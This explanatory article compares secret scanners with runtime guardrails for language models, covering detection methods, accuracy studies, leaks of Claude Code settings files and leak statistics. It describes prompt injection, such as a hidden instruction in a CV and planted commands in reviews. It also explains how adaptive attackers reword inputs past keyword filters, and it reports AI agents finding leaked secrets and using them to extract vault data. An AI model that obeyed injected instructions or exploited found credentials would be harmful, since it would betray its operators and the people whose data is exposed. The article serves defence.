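# Runtime guardrails and build-time secret scanning: why keyword filters can be bypassed and what each control is good for

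## What do secret scanners and runtime guardrails each do?

A secret scanner automatically searches code, its change history and other text for secrets, which are credentials such as API keys, tokens, passwords and private keys that grant access to whoever holds them. It runs mostly at build time, which covers everything before the software goes live, from writing the code to packaging it. A runtime guardrail runs while people are using the system. It sits outside a language model (a program that produces text in response to text) and automatically checks the model's inputs, its outputs and, in newer products, what it asks other programs to do.

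Secret scanners and runtime guardrails both often work by comparing text with a list of patterns, but they overlap little in the places they cover or the people they deal with.

### One key and the places it can leak

An online furniture shop might have a customer-support assistant built on a language model. When customers ask where their orders are, the assistant has to check the order database, which requires a key.

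The key is most likely to leak first through the source code. A developer pastes it into the program to get a test working and forgets to take it out. Anyone who can read that code can then open the database with the shop's own privileges. Microsoft's *What is secret scanning?* describes this danger. A secret scanner searches code for exposed keys, while a runtime guardrail does not read source code. GitHub, a company that hosts code for developers, runs a scanner that looks by default for the credential types of known service providers. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning*, a team can extend the search to private keys and to connection strings, the lines of text that tell a program how to reach and log in to a database. Whether the scanner catches the shop's key therefore depends on what the key looks like and which searches the team has turned on.

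Suppose the developer notices the next morning and deletes the key. Git, the program developers usually use to save their work in commits, keeps the earlier commits, so anyone who looks can still find the key in yesterday's copy. GitHub therefore scans the whole history on every branch, and rescans it periodically when it adds new secret types. It also scans issue comments, wikis and discussions of proposed changes, where people paste keys while asking colleagues for help. When a scan finds a key, the team should replace it at once. Revoking, or cancelling, the old key makes the leaked copy useless, and GitHub says removing it from the history is then often unnecessary.

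The system prompt is a less obvious hiding place. This is the operator's standing instructions, placed in the model's input before the customer's text: be polite, discuss only orders and deliveries. A developer who wants the model to use the database may put the key there as well. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, has a scenario of just this kind in OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*: a system prompt holds credentials for a tool, an attacker obtains the prompt, and the attacker uses the credentials for something else. OWASP advises developers to treat the system prompt neither as a secret nor as a security control. (The 2026 edition of the list has no entry under the old name; Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives "hidden context exposure" in eighth place.)

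Both controls can leave the system prompt unchecked. A scanner will search the prompt if it sits in a file alongside the code, but not if someone typed it into a web console. Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets operators apply guardrails to only the user's part of the input and leave out the system instructions, as described in its *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. That setting is reasonable for a chatbot, whose operator presumably trusts its own instructions, but it means the guardrail won't check a key in those instructions until the model repeats it.

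When the model does repeat the key, the customer sees it in the reply. The key may never have been in the code repository, in which case the scanner could not have found it. A guardrail on the model's output can stop the reply if one of its checks detects credentials. Microsoft's list of the risks that its Foundry guardrails detect includes personally identifiable information but not credentials. Other products do cover credentials. TrueFoundry's *Secrets Detection*, a vendor's documentation, describes a guardrail that checks the text going into and out of a model for secrets, including database connection strings.

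The last place is the tool call. A tool is an outside program that the model can call, such as an order lookup, and a model that uses tools is an agent. The key can appear in the model's request to a tool or in the tool's response, for instance in an error message that prints the connection details. Microsoft offers checks at both points, for agents only and still in preview, alongside its longer-established checks on user input and final output. An operator has to configure the tool checks. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent's violence check covers only the user's question and the final answer.

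| Where the key turns up | Does a secret scanner cover it? | Does a runtime guardrail cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Yes, if the key's type is among those it searches for | No |
| Commit history | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| System prompt | Only if the prompt sits where the scanner searches | Only if the operator includes system instructions in the check |
| Model's reply | No | Yes, if a check recognises credentials |
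| Tool call or response | No | Only if the operator has set checks at those points |

OWASP recommends keeping credentials in systems that the model does not directly access. The shop's lookup program would hold the key, and the model would only send it a request for order 4417. This prevents several of the leaks above, but it doesn't stop misuse. A customer who gets the assistant to look up a stranger's order has used the key without seeing it, and a search for the key, at build time or at runtime, would find nothing.

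### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The two main ways to manipulate a model through text are jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is user input that gets the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. For example, a customer might try one by typing a trick into a shop's chat window. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text the model reads so that it acts against its user or operator. An attacker might hide a command in a product review, knowing that the shop's assistant reads reviews.

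In practice, people use the term "prompt injection" more loosely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* also counts a user's own input as prompt injection. Microsoft separates the two in Prompt Shields, its detector for such attempts, as "user prompt attacks" (formerly "jailbreak risk detection") and "document attacks". The distinction is useful because the text arrives by different routes. Microsoft checks for user prompt attacks in the user's input, and for document attacks in both the user's input and tool output.

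Either trick works because a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this argument at length in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. The model processes the recruiter's request and the hidden instruction in the same way, as text from which it predicts what comes next. If the model can use tools, David C says, the damage could be as bad as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

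It is less clear how often this happens. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is first in the 2026 ranking. OWASP (2026) says the new edition is based on thousands of real incidents, but Infosecurity Magazine notes that relatively few recorded incidents involve prompt injection. Its first place probably reflects how bad practitioners think the problem could be, not how much harm it has done so far.

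### Three kinds of guardrail

The simplest guardrail is a keyword filter, which blocks text matching a list of words or character patterns. Amazon Bedrock's word filter is a current example. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes how it checks prompts and replies for exact matches with up to 10,000 custom entries of at most three words each.

A classifier guardrail uses a trained model to classify text as allowed or disallowed. Microsoft's Foundry guardrails work this way, with separate categories for content such as hate, violence and self-harm. The operator sets a severity threshold for each category.

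The remaining kind uses a language model as a judge. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* describes how this works in the company's NeMo Guardrails toolkit. The system puts the user's message or the draft reply into a prompt that asks whether to block it, then acts on the yes-or-no answer. An operator can run several checks in a row, such as one for inappropriate content and another for leaks of internal data. The judge can be a separate model or the assistant's own model called a second time. NVIDIA warns that the result depends heavily on how well the judge follows its prompt. The British government's chat assistant also uses this method. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, one call to the model checks the user's question for jailbreak attempts, and another checks the answer against numbered rules and returns the numbers of any it breaks.

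Products combine these kinds of checks. AWS offers word lists, classifiers and custom character patterns in one guardrail, and OpenAI's *Guardrails* software library includes moderation, jailbreak detection, and checks for personal data and unwanted web addresses.

A filter's miss rate is the share of bad items it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. The two rates have different denominators, so when bad items are rare, most flagged items can be harmless even if the false positive rate is low. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its guardrail has a miss rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%. The guardrail blocks 90 attacks and misses 10, but it also blocks 999 harmless messages, so only about one in twelve blocked messages is an attack. The same can happen with a secret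 scanner, because most code is harmless. However, a developer can review a false alarm and dismiss it, while a wrongly blocked customer gets no answer.

### Accidents and opponents, form and meaning

Microsoft presents secret scanning as protection against the misuse of secrets "committed accidentally". The developer at the furniture shop did not disguise the key, would be glad of the warning, and will make much the same mistake again. Criminals also search public code for keys, but they are looking for the same strings as the scanner and have no reason to hide them from it. The shop needs to find the key before they do. A scanner is a weak defence against a dishonest employee, who can copy the key out by hand.

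A guardrail also has to handle accidents, such as customers pasting their card numbers into chat windows or models revealing information unprompted, as well as adaptive attackers, who study a defence and change their attempts until one passes. OWASP expects that people will almost certainly work out many of an application's rules just by using it and watching its responses. A miss rate measured on a fixed set of test messages is much less informative against an adaptive attacker. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, someone who made twenty attempts would succeed at least once about 88% of the time, and an adaptive attacker should do better because each refusal reveals something about the defence. Repeated attempts do leave traces. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right.

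Ansari's (2026) survey, *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use, a wider class than guardrails, and found commercial technology already in production for fifteen of them. This held only where the company running the system was cooperative and its users had low to medium capability. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement (a second rater checked seven of the twenty), but the condition fits the division that OWASP and David C describe.

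The two controls also differ greatly in what they look for. Many credentials have a known form, so a program can search for them without understanding the surrounding text. GitHub can then check with the service that issued a credential whether it is still active. Most guardrails have to classify text by its meaning, and no issuer can confirm whether the result is right. A customer whose account was broken into and one planning a break-in may use nearly the same words to ask the shop's assistant how someone could get into an account. The sample question in NVIDIA's output check is whether a reply is "illegal, unethical, or harmful to any person", and thoughtful people would disagree about many cases.

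Neither difference is absolute. Ordinary passwords have no fixed form, and GitHub uses AI to look for them. A keyword filter is a guardrail that matches only form. It works well for blocking a list of competitors' names but badly for stopping attacks. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases because there are endless ways to reword an attack. Some cases involve both kinds of control. GitHub runs secret scanning on the code that its Copilot cloud agent writes, much as it would for a human developer. But it also warns that the agent could leak sensitive information "either accidentally or due to malicious user input", so it restricts the agent's internet access.

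Most of what guardrails do is unrelated to credentials. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* lists personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric among the things to keep out of answers. AWS gives the example of a bank that wants its chatbot to avoid illegal investment advice, and also offers checks for replies that the source documents don't support. A furniture shop with no secrets in its code repository still needs something to stop its assistant from abusing a customer or inventing a refund policy. Even a very good output filter does nothing about a database key in last year's commits.

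## How does a secret scanner recognise a credential, and what does it miss?

The furniture shop's old database key may be one short string in millions of lines of code. To find it, most scanners first look for text with the format of a credential. They may then measure how random the text looks, search the nearby words for clues, and check with the key's issuer whether it still works. The scanner then sends an alert or, if the team uses push protection, blocks the commit before it reaches the shared repository. Scanners don't take all these steps for every kind of credential, which explains much of what they miss.

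### Matching the shape of a key

A scanner usually starts with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the strings to match. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) quotes a rule for keys issued by Stripe, a payments company. The rule matches "sk" or "pk", an underscore, "test" or "live", another underscore, and then 10 to 32 letters or digits. Very little else in a program has that form. GitHub's scanner and Gitleaks, a free scanner that developers can run on their own machines, both use rules written for particular providers' keys. But the Stripe rule also matches a dummy key made of the right prefix and a row of ones, which a developer might put in a manual.

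Many credentials have no such form, so scanners fall back on looser patterns. Whispers, another free scanner, treats any name ending in "key" or "token" as a sign of a credential, so it reports placeholders such as "sampletoken". It also misses keys whose labels have the word somewhere else. A common password rule flags "pwd", which on Unix systems is the command for showing the current folder. Rules for private keys often look for the header line above the key, and Basak and colleagues found that these rules also match templates with no key underneath.

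According to *Supported secret scanning patterns*, GitHub's scanner uses regular expressions to detect providers' keys, private keys and database connection strings, and uses AI only for passwords and other unstructured secrets.

### Measuring randomness

Computers usually generate API keys at random, while people tend to choose names and passwords that they can remember. Some scanners try to exploit this difference. TruffleHog, also free, can calculate a string's Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the string's characters are spread. In bits per character, the formula is

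H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the string that one character takes up, and the sum runs over all the different characters in it.

In "password", the letter s appears twice among the eight characters and contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits. Each of the other six letters appears once and contributes 0.125 × 3 = 0.375 bits. The total entropy is 2.75 bits per character. A string of 20 different characters has log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits per character.

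A scanner that flags everything above 3.5 bits will catch the 20-character string but miss "password", which scores 2.75. Lowering the threshold enough to catch "password" doesn't help much, because the scanner would also flag "delivery", which scores the same, and "customer", which scores 3. A furniture shop's code will be full of both words, so the scanner would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

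Choosing passwords at random doesn't solve the problem either, because a string of n characters can't score more than log₂ n bits. An eight-character password can't score more than 3 bits, and with a threshold of 3.5 bits, the scanner would miss every password shorter than 12 characters. A key written in hexadecimal can't score more than 4 bits, however long it is, because hexadecimal uses only 16 symbols.

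High scores are unreliable too. The first 20 letters of the alphabet, in order, score 4.32 bits, because the formula ignores the order of the characters. Basak and colleagues give the example of "ThisIsAReallyLongString", which scores about 4.1 bits, roughly the same as the long jumble of letters and digits they compare it with. They also found many false alarms about commit IDs, the long hexadecimal labels that Git gives to each saved change. A commit ID looks as random as a key but doesn't give access to anything.

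### Using context and checking with the issuer

The words around a string can help a scanner tell keys from harmless text of the same shape. Basak and colleagues describe a rule for Strava, a fitness app, that matches any run of 40 digits and lower-case letters. A full commit ID usually fits that pattern too, so the rule would flag huge numbers of them if it checked nothing else. To avoid this, the rule also requires the word "strava" within 40 characters of the match. As a result, the scanner will miss a Strava key pasted without that word nearby.

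A check with the issuer is much stronger evidence. If Stripe confirms that a key works, the scanner has found a live credential, whatever the string's entropy. But the scanner needs to know which issuer to check with. A Stripe key's format identifies Stripe, while an ordinary password could open any of thousands of systems, so GitHub doesn't offer validity checks for passwords or generic patterns. It also doesn't offer them for some providers' keys. GitHub's *About secret scanning patterns* lists alerts and push protection, but no validity check, for a key from Adafruit, an electronics company.

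It would therefore be a mistake to deal only with the keys that a scanner has confirmed as live. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that teams that prioritise this way miss 46% of critical secrets. GitGuardian sells scanners and has an interest in promoting broader detection, but it is hard to dispute that these teams miss some critical secrets, since "not confirmed" often just means that no check exists.

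### Alerting or blocking

Once the scanner finds a match, it can report the leak or stop it. Microsoft keeps a separate list of tokens for each in its version of GitHub's scanner. Some tokens trigger an alert during the push, when the developer sends commits to the shared repository, while others trigger one only afterwards, when the key is already in the history.

Blocking a push is better than sending an alert when the match is right, but a false match interrupts someone's work. This may be why push protection covers less than alerts do. GitHub warned in an older edition of its documentation that push protection may skip old token formats, which cause more false alarms.

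Teams can also scan at other points. Several of the tools that Basak and colleagues reviewed can run on the developer's computer and reject a commit, or run just before deployment and stop the release. As of June 2026, GitHub also scans code that other companies' AI agents write in a repository, and the agent tries to fix any problem the scan finds before it finishes (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026).

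### How accurate are scanners?

Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) published the first large-scale study of secrets on GitHub. They watched new public commits for nearly six months and searched a snapshot of 13% of open-source repositories. Such a study can show that leaks are common, but measuring what a scanner misses is harder because someone first has to establish which strings are real secrets.

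The SecretBench dataset comes from running 761 regular expressions over 818 public GitHub repositories, which produced 97,479 candidate secrets. Two of the researchers then labelled the candidates by hand and judged 15,084 to be true secrets. Only 4,457 of these were distinct, because many were copies of the same secret in different files or commits.

Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on these repositories and reported each tool's precision (the share of its alerts that are real secrets) and recall (the share of real secrets that it finds). The recall figures below count a secret as found if the tool reported it at least once in the right repository.

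| Scanner | Precision | Recall | Distinct passwords found, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | 46% | 88% | 51 |
| GitHub | 75% | 36% | 14 |
| TruffleHog | 6% | 52% | 10 |
| SpectralOps | Under 1% | 67% | 33 |
| "Commercial X" (vendor anonymous) | 25% | 48% | 34 |
| ggshield (GitGuardian) | 19% | 46% | 9 |
| Whispers | Under 1% | 38% | 11 |
| git-secrets | 5% | 21% | 5 |
| Repo-supervisor | 2% | 17% | 9 |

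No tool did well on both measures. GitHub's scanner raised 1,721 alerts, three-quarters of which were correct, but it missed nearly two-thirds of the distinct secrets. SpectralOps found two-thirds of the secrets but raised more than 1.5 million alerts, too many for any team to read. Basak and colleagues quote an older warning that a tool with too many false alarms can end up missing everything because people stop using it.

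GitHub's recall falls to 3% if the tool has to report every copy of a secret with the right commit, file and line. A team needs those locations to remove every copy from its code, but one alert is enough to revoke the key, so the 36% figure is probably fairer for most purposes.

The results also depend on the type of secret. TruffleHog found 65 of the 66 distinct database and server addresses but only 10 of the 60 passwords. These addresses have a recognisable structure, so a scanner can find a password inside one but miss the same password on its own line.

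Many of the misses had simple causes. Some rules were faulty or out of date, and TruffleHog had no rules at all for certain providers. GitGuardian's tool skipped HTML files to avoid false alarms, although HTML was among the five file types with the most secrets. The tools also missed different secrets. Gitleaks reported only 18% of the distinct secrets that GitGuardian's tool found. Basak and colleagues conclude that teams shouldn't rely on a single scanner.

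These figures are for 2022 and 2023 versions of the tools, and the dataset probably makes scanners look better than they are. SecretBench includes only candidates that matched at least one of its 761 regular expressions, so a secret that matched none of them can't count as a miss. Passwords make up only about 1% of the true secrets, so overall recall mostly reflects how well a tool finds keys and tokens.

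Language models might be better at using context. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025) took candidates from SecretBench, cut out a window of 200 characters around each, and had a model decide whether the candidate was a real secret. They tested general-purpose models on 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a precision of 82% and a recall of 86% without examples in the prompt, and 93% and 95% with several. LLaMA-3.1 8B, a much smaller model that a company can run on its own machines, did better still after training on SecretBench. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.985.

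That is a large improvement on the tools in the table, but the two sets of figures aren't comparable. Half the strings in Rahman and colleagues' test were real secrets, compared with about 15% of the candidates in SecretBench as a whole. GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless strings. With the same error rates and SecretBench's proportions, its precision would fall from 93% to about 72%, still far above Gitleaks' 46%. The trained model's score may also be too high, because SecretBench contains so many copies of the same secrets that some may have appeared in both the training and the test data.

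A more basic limit is that regular expressions still did the searching. The language model only sorted what they found, so it could remove false alarms but couldn't recover a secret the patterns had missed. Machine learning doesn't guarantee precision either, as the 2023 comparison showed with SpectralOps and Commercial X, which both used it.

### The Claude Code settings files

A November 2026 study by the security company Apiiro tested scanners on a very different mix of secrets. It concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which can run commands on a developer's computer. Claude Code asks for permission before most commands, but developers can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule in a settings file inside the project folder. If the rule records the exact command and the command contains a password, the file then contains the password in plain text.

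The file should stay on the developer's machine, but when Apiiro searched public GitHub between 1 and 3 November, it found 104,185 copies in 103,617 repositories. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, 1,122 of the copies (about 1.1%) contained a total of 1,379 different secrets. These included 379 database passwords, 122 powerful keys for the database service Supabase, 43 logins for remote servers and 23 AWS keys. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations were also affected, including one that had exposed the database owner's password for a medical-records app.

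Apiiro's headline total of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories also covers older versions of the settings file, a shared settings file that teams publish on purpose, and saved transcripts of conversations with coding agents. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,160 secrets from these other places.

Apiiro classified strings as credentials by their format and context without testing them, so some may have been no longer valid or never real, as menow.fr's *Claude Code* points out. One organisation confirmed that its key had been live. GitGuardian later did a different count, which covered everything people had pushed to GitHub since January 2025, including files they had since deleted. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian found 31,088 distinct credentials,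 of which 5,343, or about one in six, worked when it detected them.

Accounts differ on how the files became public. Claude Code adds the settings file to a list of files for Git to ignore, but the list applies only on that developer's computer, and it has no effect if Git is already tracking the file. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand. The evidence mostly contradicts this. GitGuardian checked about 3,000 cases, and in all of them the secret was in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. Apiiro traced 1,105 repositories, and in 539 of them a commit that listed Claude as co-author had changed the file.

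Apiiro also ran Gitleaks and TruffleHog on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 files and TruffleHog 643, so they missed about 50% and 43% respectively. Both tools missed 215 files (19%), and both flagged only 300, which fits Basak and colleagues' finding that different scanners find different secrets.

Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* quotes Apiiro's explanation that a password typed into a command is "an ordinary word in an ordinary command line". Suppose the furniture shop's developer lets Claude Code log in to the order database with the password "walnut22". A colleague reading the command would spot the password immediately, but a scanner may miss it. The password has no provider's prefix, and there is no provider the scanner can check it with. Its entropy is at most 3 bits because it has only eight characters. The text before it may be the database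 program's one-letter password option, which matches no keyword rule.

Gitleaks' 88% recall on SecretBench, though a fair result for a collection dominated by private keys and tokens, was a poor guide to how it would do on Apiiro's settings files. Passwords and database addresses together made up about 2% of the true secrets in SecretBench, while database passwords alone made up more than a quarter of those in Apiiro's files.

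Users had already been reporting the problem since August 2025. In April 2026, TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reported that the security firm Lakera had searched about 46,500 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Lakera found the settings file in 428 packages, and 33 of those files contained credentials.

GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* recommends that teams block the file by name, rejecting any push that adds it, so that no tool has to recognise the password inside. GitLab, a code host like GitHub, warns that this rule checks only new files, so teams have to clean up existing copies first. It also suggests scanning every push for tokens, since a key can turn up in any file. For this one file, though, blocking by name is probably more reliable, because it works equally well for a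 random token and a password like "walnut22".

### Keys that are made to be found

Scanners work best when the issuer has designed its keys to be recognisable. GitLab's access tokens begin with "glpat-". A random string of letters, digits, hyphens and underscores has about a one in 69 billion chance of beginning with those six characters. The prefix takes almost no effort to add and doesn't make the rest of the token any easier to guess.

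Credentials without a prefix are much harder to recognise. The version of TruffleHog that Basak and colleagues tested treated GitLab's prefix as optional, presumably to catch tokens without one. As a result, it reported part of a web address in GitLab's documentation as a token, because the fragment was about the right length and the word "gitlab" was nearby.

The issuer can also confirm whether a key is live. If the issuer is one of GitHub's partners, GitHub can notify it directly when a key leaks. Some issuers search for leaked keys themselves. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a Google tool that searches old and new published software packages for leaked Google Cloud credentials.

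Scanners don't automatically support a company's keys when it starts issuing them. The cloud security company Wiz examined 50 leading AI companies and found that 65% had leaked verified secrets on GitHub. TechRadar's *Leading AI companies keep leaking their own information on GitHub* reports that traditional scanners often missed the key types of newer providers such as Cohere and Pinecone. In ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*, Wiz advises any company with a new key format to ask scanner makers to support it.

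A recognisable key is also easier for a thief to find. In September 2025 the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through npm packages, ran TruffleHog on its victims' files to find credentials. The prefix is worth having only if someone revokes the key before a thief uses it.

Everything so far applies to keys that nobody has disguised. A developer can hide a key by storing it in an altered form and having the program restore it when it runs. GitHub recognises only some types of key in re-encoded form, and a scanner can't check a string with the issuer if it never detects the string. Many scanners also let teams write rules for ignoring known dummy secrets, and a dishonest developer could use such a rule to hide a real one.

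## How much has scanning code reduced the harm from leaked credentials?

Secret scanners can reduce harm by blocking some keys before they reach the shared repository, which is called push protection, and by alerting the team to leaked keys so it can revoke them before a thief uses them. But teams often don't revoke them. Most of the working keys that GitGuardian found on public GitHub in 2022 still worked in January 2026, so the number of leaks a scanner finds is a poor measure of how much harm it prevents.

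### Counting the leaks

GitGuardian scans public GitHub commits and counts the new secrets it detects. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at 28,649,024, up 34% from 2024, the largest yearly rise the company has recorded.

| Year | New secrets found | Active developers on public GitHub | Share of that year's valid secrets that still worked at the latest test |
|---|---|---|---|
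| 2021 | 11 million | 11.5 million | – |
| 2022 | 14 million | 13.3 million | 64% |
| 2023 | 18 million | 15 million | 66% |
| 2024 | 21 million | 17.1 million | 70% |
| 2025 | 29 million | 22.8 million | 77% |

The rise in 2025 is less alarming given GitHub's growth. Active developers increased by 33%, so secrets per developer barely changed, at about 1.25. GitGuardian also counted about 1.94 billion public commits, up 43%, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The rate per commit is the better guide to whether developers are getting more careful, but the total matters more to a thief, because every extra key is another chance to get in.

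Neither trend shows what scanning achieved, because GitGuardian can't count the keys that push protection stops from becoming public. The 28.65 million secrets it did count are all ones that prevention failed to stop. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that GitHub's scanner runs automatically and free of charge on public repositories, so these secrets were in places GitHub was already scanning. Some were probably of kinds that GitHub doesn't look for. For others, it may have sent an alert only after the key was public.

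The count also depends on GitGuardian's detectors, which raised many false alarms and missed many secrets in Basak and colleagues' 2023 comparison. GitGuardian may have improved its detection since then, but any false alarms would inflate the count and any missed secrets would lower it. The company sells scanners, so it benefits from reporting a large and growing number.

### Commits written with an AI assistant

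GitGuardian found a leak rate of 3.2% for commits co-authored by Claude Code, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. This doesn't show that the assistant doubles the risk, because the two groups may contain different kinds of work. People often use coding assistants to build new projects quickly, and a new project may need keys for a database, a payment company and a couple of AI services, while an average public commit might only correct a spelling mistake. Claude Code's commits could therefore contain more keys even if it had no effect on how careful people are with them.

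GitGuardian warns against blaming the tool alone, since developers decide what to accept and push, and can override warnings. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* also reports that the rates for Claude Code and human developers began to converge around September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new model may have been more careful with keys, or people may have started using the assistant for different work. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare similar developers doing similar tasks with and without the assistant.

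GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked keys for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024, including 113,000 for the Chinese company DeepSeek. These keys made up about 4% of all the secrets it found in 2025 and about 8% of the increase in that total since 2024.

A smaller group of leaks, in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), has a clearer cause. MCP is a standard way to connect language models to outside tools and data, and GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in its configuration files on public GitHub. Popular setup guides often tell developers to put an API key directly in the file. If the furniture shop's developer follows such a guide to connect the assistant to the order database, the database password may end up in a file next to the code. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* points out that developers copy sample configurations, so one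 bad example can spread widely. Correcting the guide would prevent many of these copies, which a scanner would otherwise have to catch one by one.

GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 of the 24,008 secrets (8.8%) were valid. The others weren't necessarily harmless, but none of these totals is a count of working keys.

### Deleting a key and revoking it

Deleting a leaked key from the latest version of the code leaves it in earlier commits. The team can rewrite the history to remove it there too, but this doesn't affect copies other people have already made. ARTEX, a program that uses AI agents to test computer systems for weaknesses, shows how hard it is to take back public code. Its author closed the project to the public after the security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that a criminal had used it. By then, other users had made more than 12,000 copies on GitHub. Help Net Security's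 *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that archived and renamed versions are still circulating. Any key in the project's old commits would have spread with the copies that included them.

Revoking a leaked key makes every copy useless, including those the team doesn't know about. The team still has to check what happened before the key was revoked, because a thief may have used it to create a new account or a second key, and revoking the first key won't remove those.

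GitGuardian's retests suggest that most teams fail to revoke leaked secrets. Nearly 70% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% still worked in January 2026. About one in twelve of the remaining secrets stopped working during that year. At that rate, half of the rest would still work after nearly eight more years.

The table suggests that teams tend to revoke a key early or not at all. Of the valid secrets found in 2025, 23% had stopped working by the latest test, compared with 36% of those found in 2022, which teams had three more years to revoke. The comparison is rough because these are different sets of keys.

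The 64% figure probably makes teams look somewhat worse than they are, because it covers only secrets that worked when GitGuardian first checked them. A team that revoked its key within minutes may not be in the sample. GitGuardian also says that many of the secrets it can validate are low-impact, and some owners may have decided that a key to an abandoned test project wasn't worth revoking. Such decisions are unlikely to explain most of the keys, though.

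GitGuardian says that teams leave leaked keys alone because replacing them could interrupt a live service. Ignorance doesn't seem to be the main reason for the delay, since the company has sent nearly 12 million emails to around 6 million developers to tell them about leaks. The furniture shop's website, warehouse system and assistant might all use the same database key. If the developer revokes it, all three will stop working until someone gives them the new one. The team first has to find out which programs use the key, and that can take days if nobody has kept a record. Giving each program its own key would make the decision to revoke one much easier.

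Microsoft itself seems to have made this mistake. In mid-May 2026, an attacker used stolen credentials for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and publishes code automatically, to release malicious Python packages in Microsoft's name. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026), the company apparently never replaced the credentials, and the same attacker used them about a month later to compromise 73 of its repositories. A better scanner would not have helped, because Microsoft already had good reason to think the credentials had been stolen.

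### How quickly thieves can use a key

Leaving an old key active has always been risky, but a thief used to have to find it among millions of repositories and work out what it gave access to. AI agents can now do much of that work. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an agentic AI tool, to search GitHub for the secrets that applications use to identify themselves to Microsoft's cloud services. The agents then signed in as those applications.

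In one case, an agent found such a secret and began taking data from Azure Key Vault five minutes after it started searching. Key Vault is a Microsoft service for storing credentials, so one badly kept secret gave the agent access to others that the company had stored properly. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an article sponsored by GitGuardian, adds that some of the agent's requests to the vault failed at first, but the agent corrected them without human help and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

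Accounts differ on which software the agent used. Help Net Security presents the case as part of the ARTEX campaign, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* reports that Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general. The difference hardly matters to a company with a leaked key, because ARTEX is one of several such programs and mostly uses familiar security tools.

The case shows that a company can't count on noticing a break-in and revoking the key before it loses any data. The sign-in was also hard to spot, because the agent used a valid credential and looked like an ordinary application. The case doesn't show that a new leak leads to a theft within five minutes, because the five minutes run from the start of the agent's search, and the key may have been public for years by then. It is also a single case and, as Infobae stresses, not an average.

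GitGuardian then tested how well an agent could find secrets. Its researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository, some in configuration files and others in old commits or on side branches. They gave the repository to a version of ARTEX with no secret scanner. In some prompts they asked the agent to look for exposed secrets, and in others only for a general assessment of the repository's security.

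The agent found eight of the nine credentials every time it investigated the repository. It began looking for them within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt didn't mention credentials. One of the eight was an AWS key that the researchers had deleted one commit after adding it. The agent's language model refused to use any of the credentials, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent would use a key it found to steal data.

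A repository with nine planted secrets is a small test, and GitGuardian benefits from making the threat look serious. But the result is plausible, because GitHub's scanner also searches old commits and side branches. The result also weakens the case for leaving a key active because it is buried in the history. Microsoft and GitGuardian both advise treating any secret in a public repository as stolen, and revoking or replacing it without waiting for signs of misuse.

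### What would a fair measure of the benefit be?

Counting the pushes that GitHub blocks would probably overstate how much harm scanning has prevented. Some blocked keys are dummies, and a few developers would soon have noticed the mistake themselves. Other developers override the block or send the key to a colleague in a chat message instead, so the key still leaks even though the push was counted as blocked. About 28% of the leaks in GitGuardian's data occurred only outside code repositories, in places such as Slack and Jira, and SC Media reports that these were somewhat more likely to be serious than leaks in internal code.

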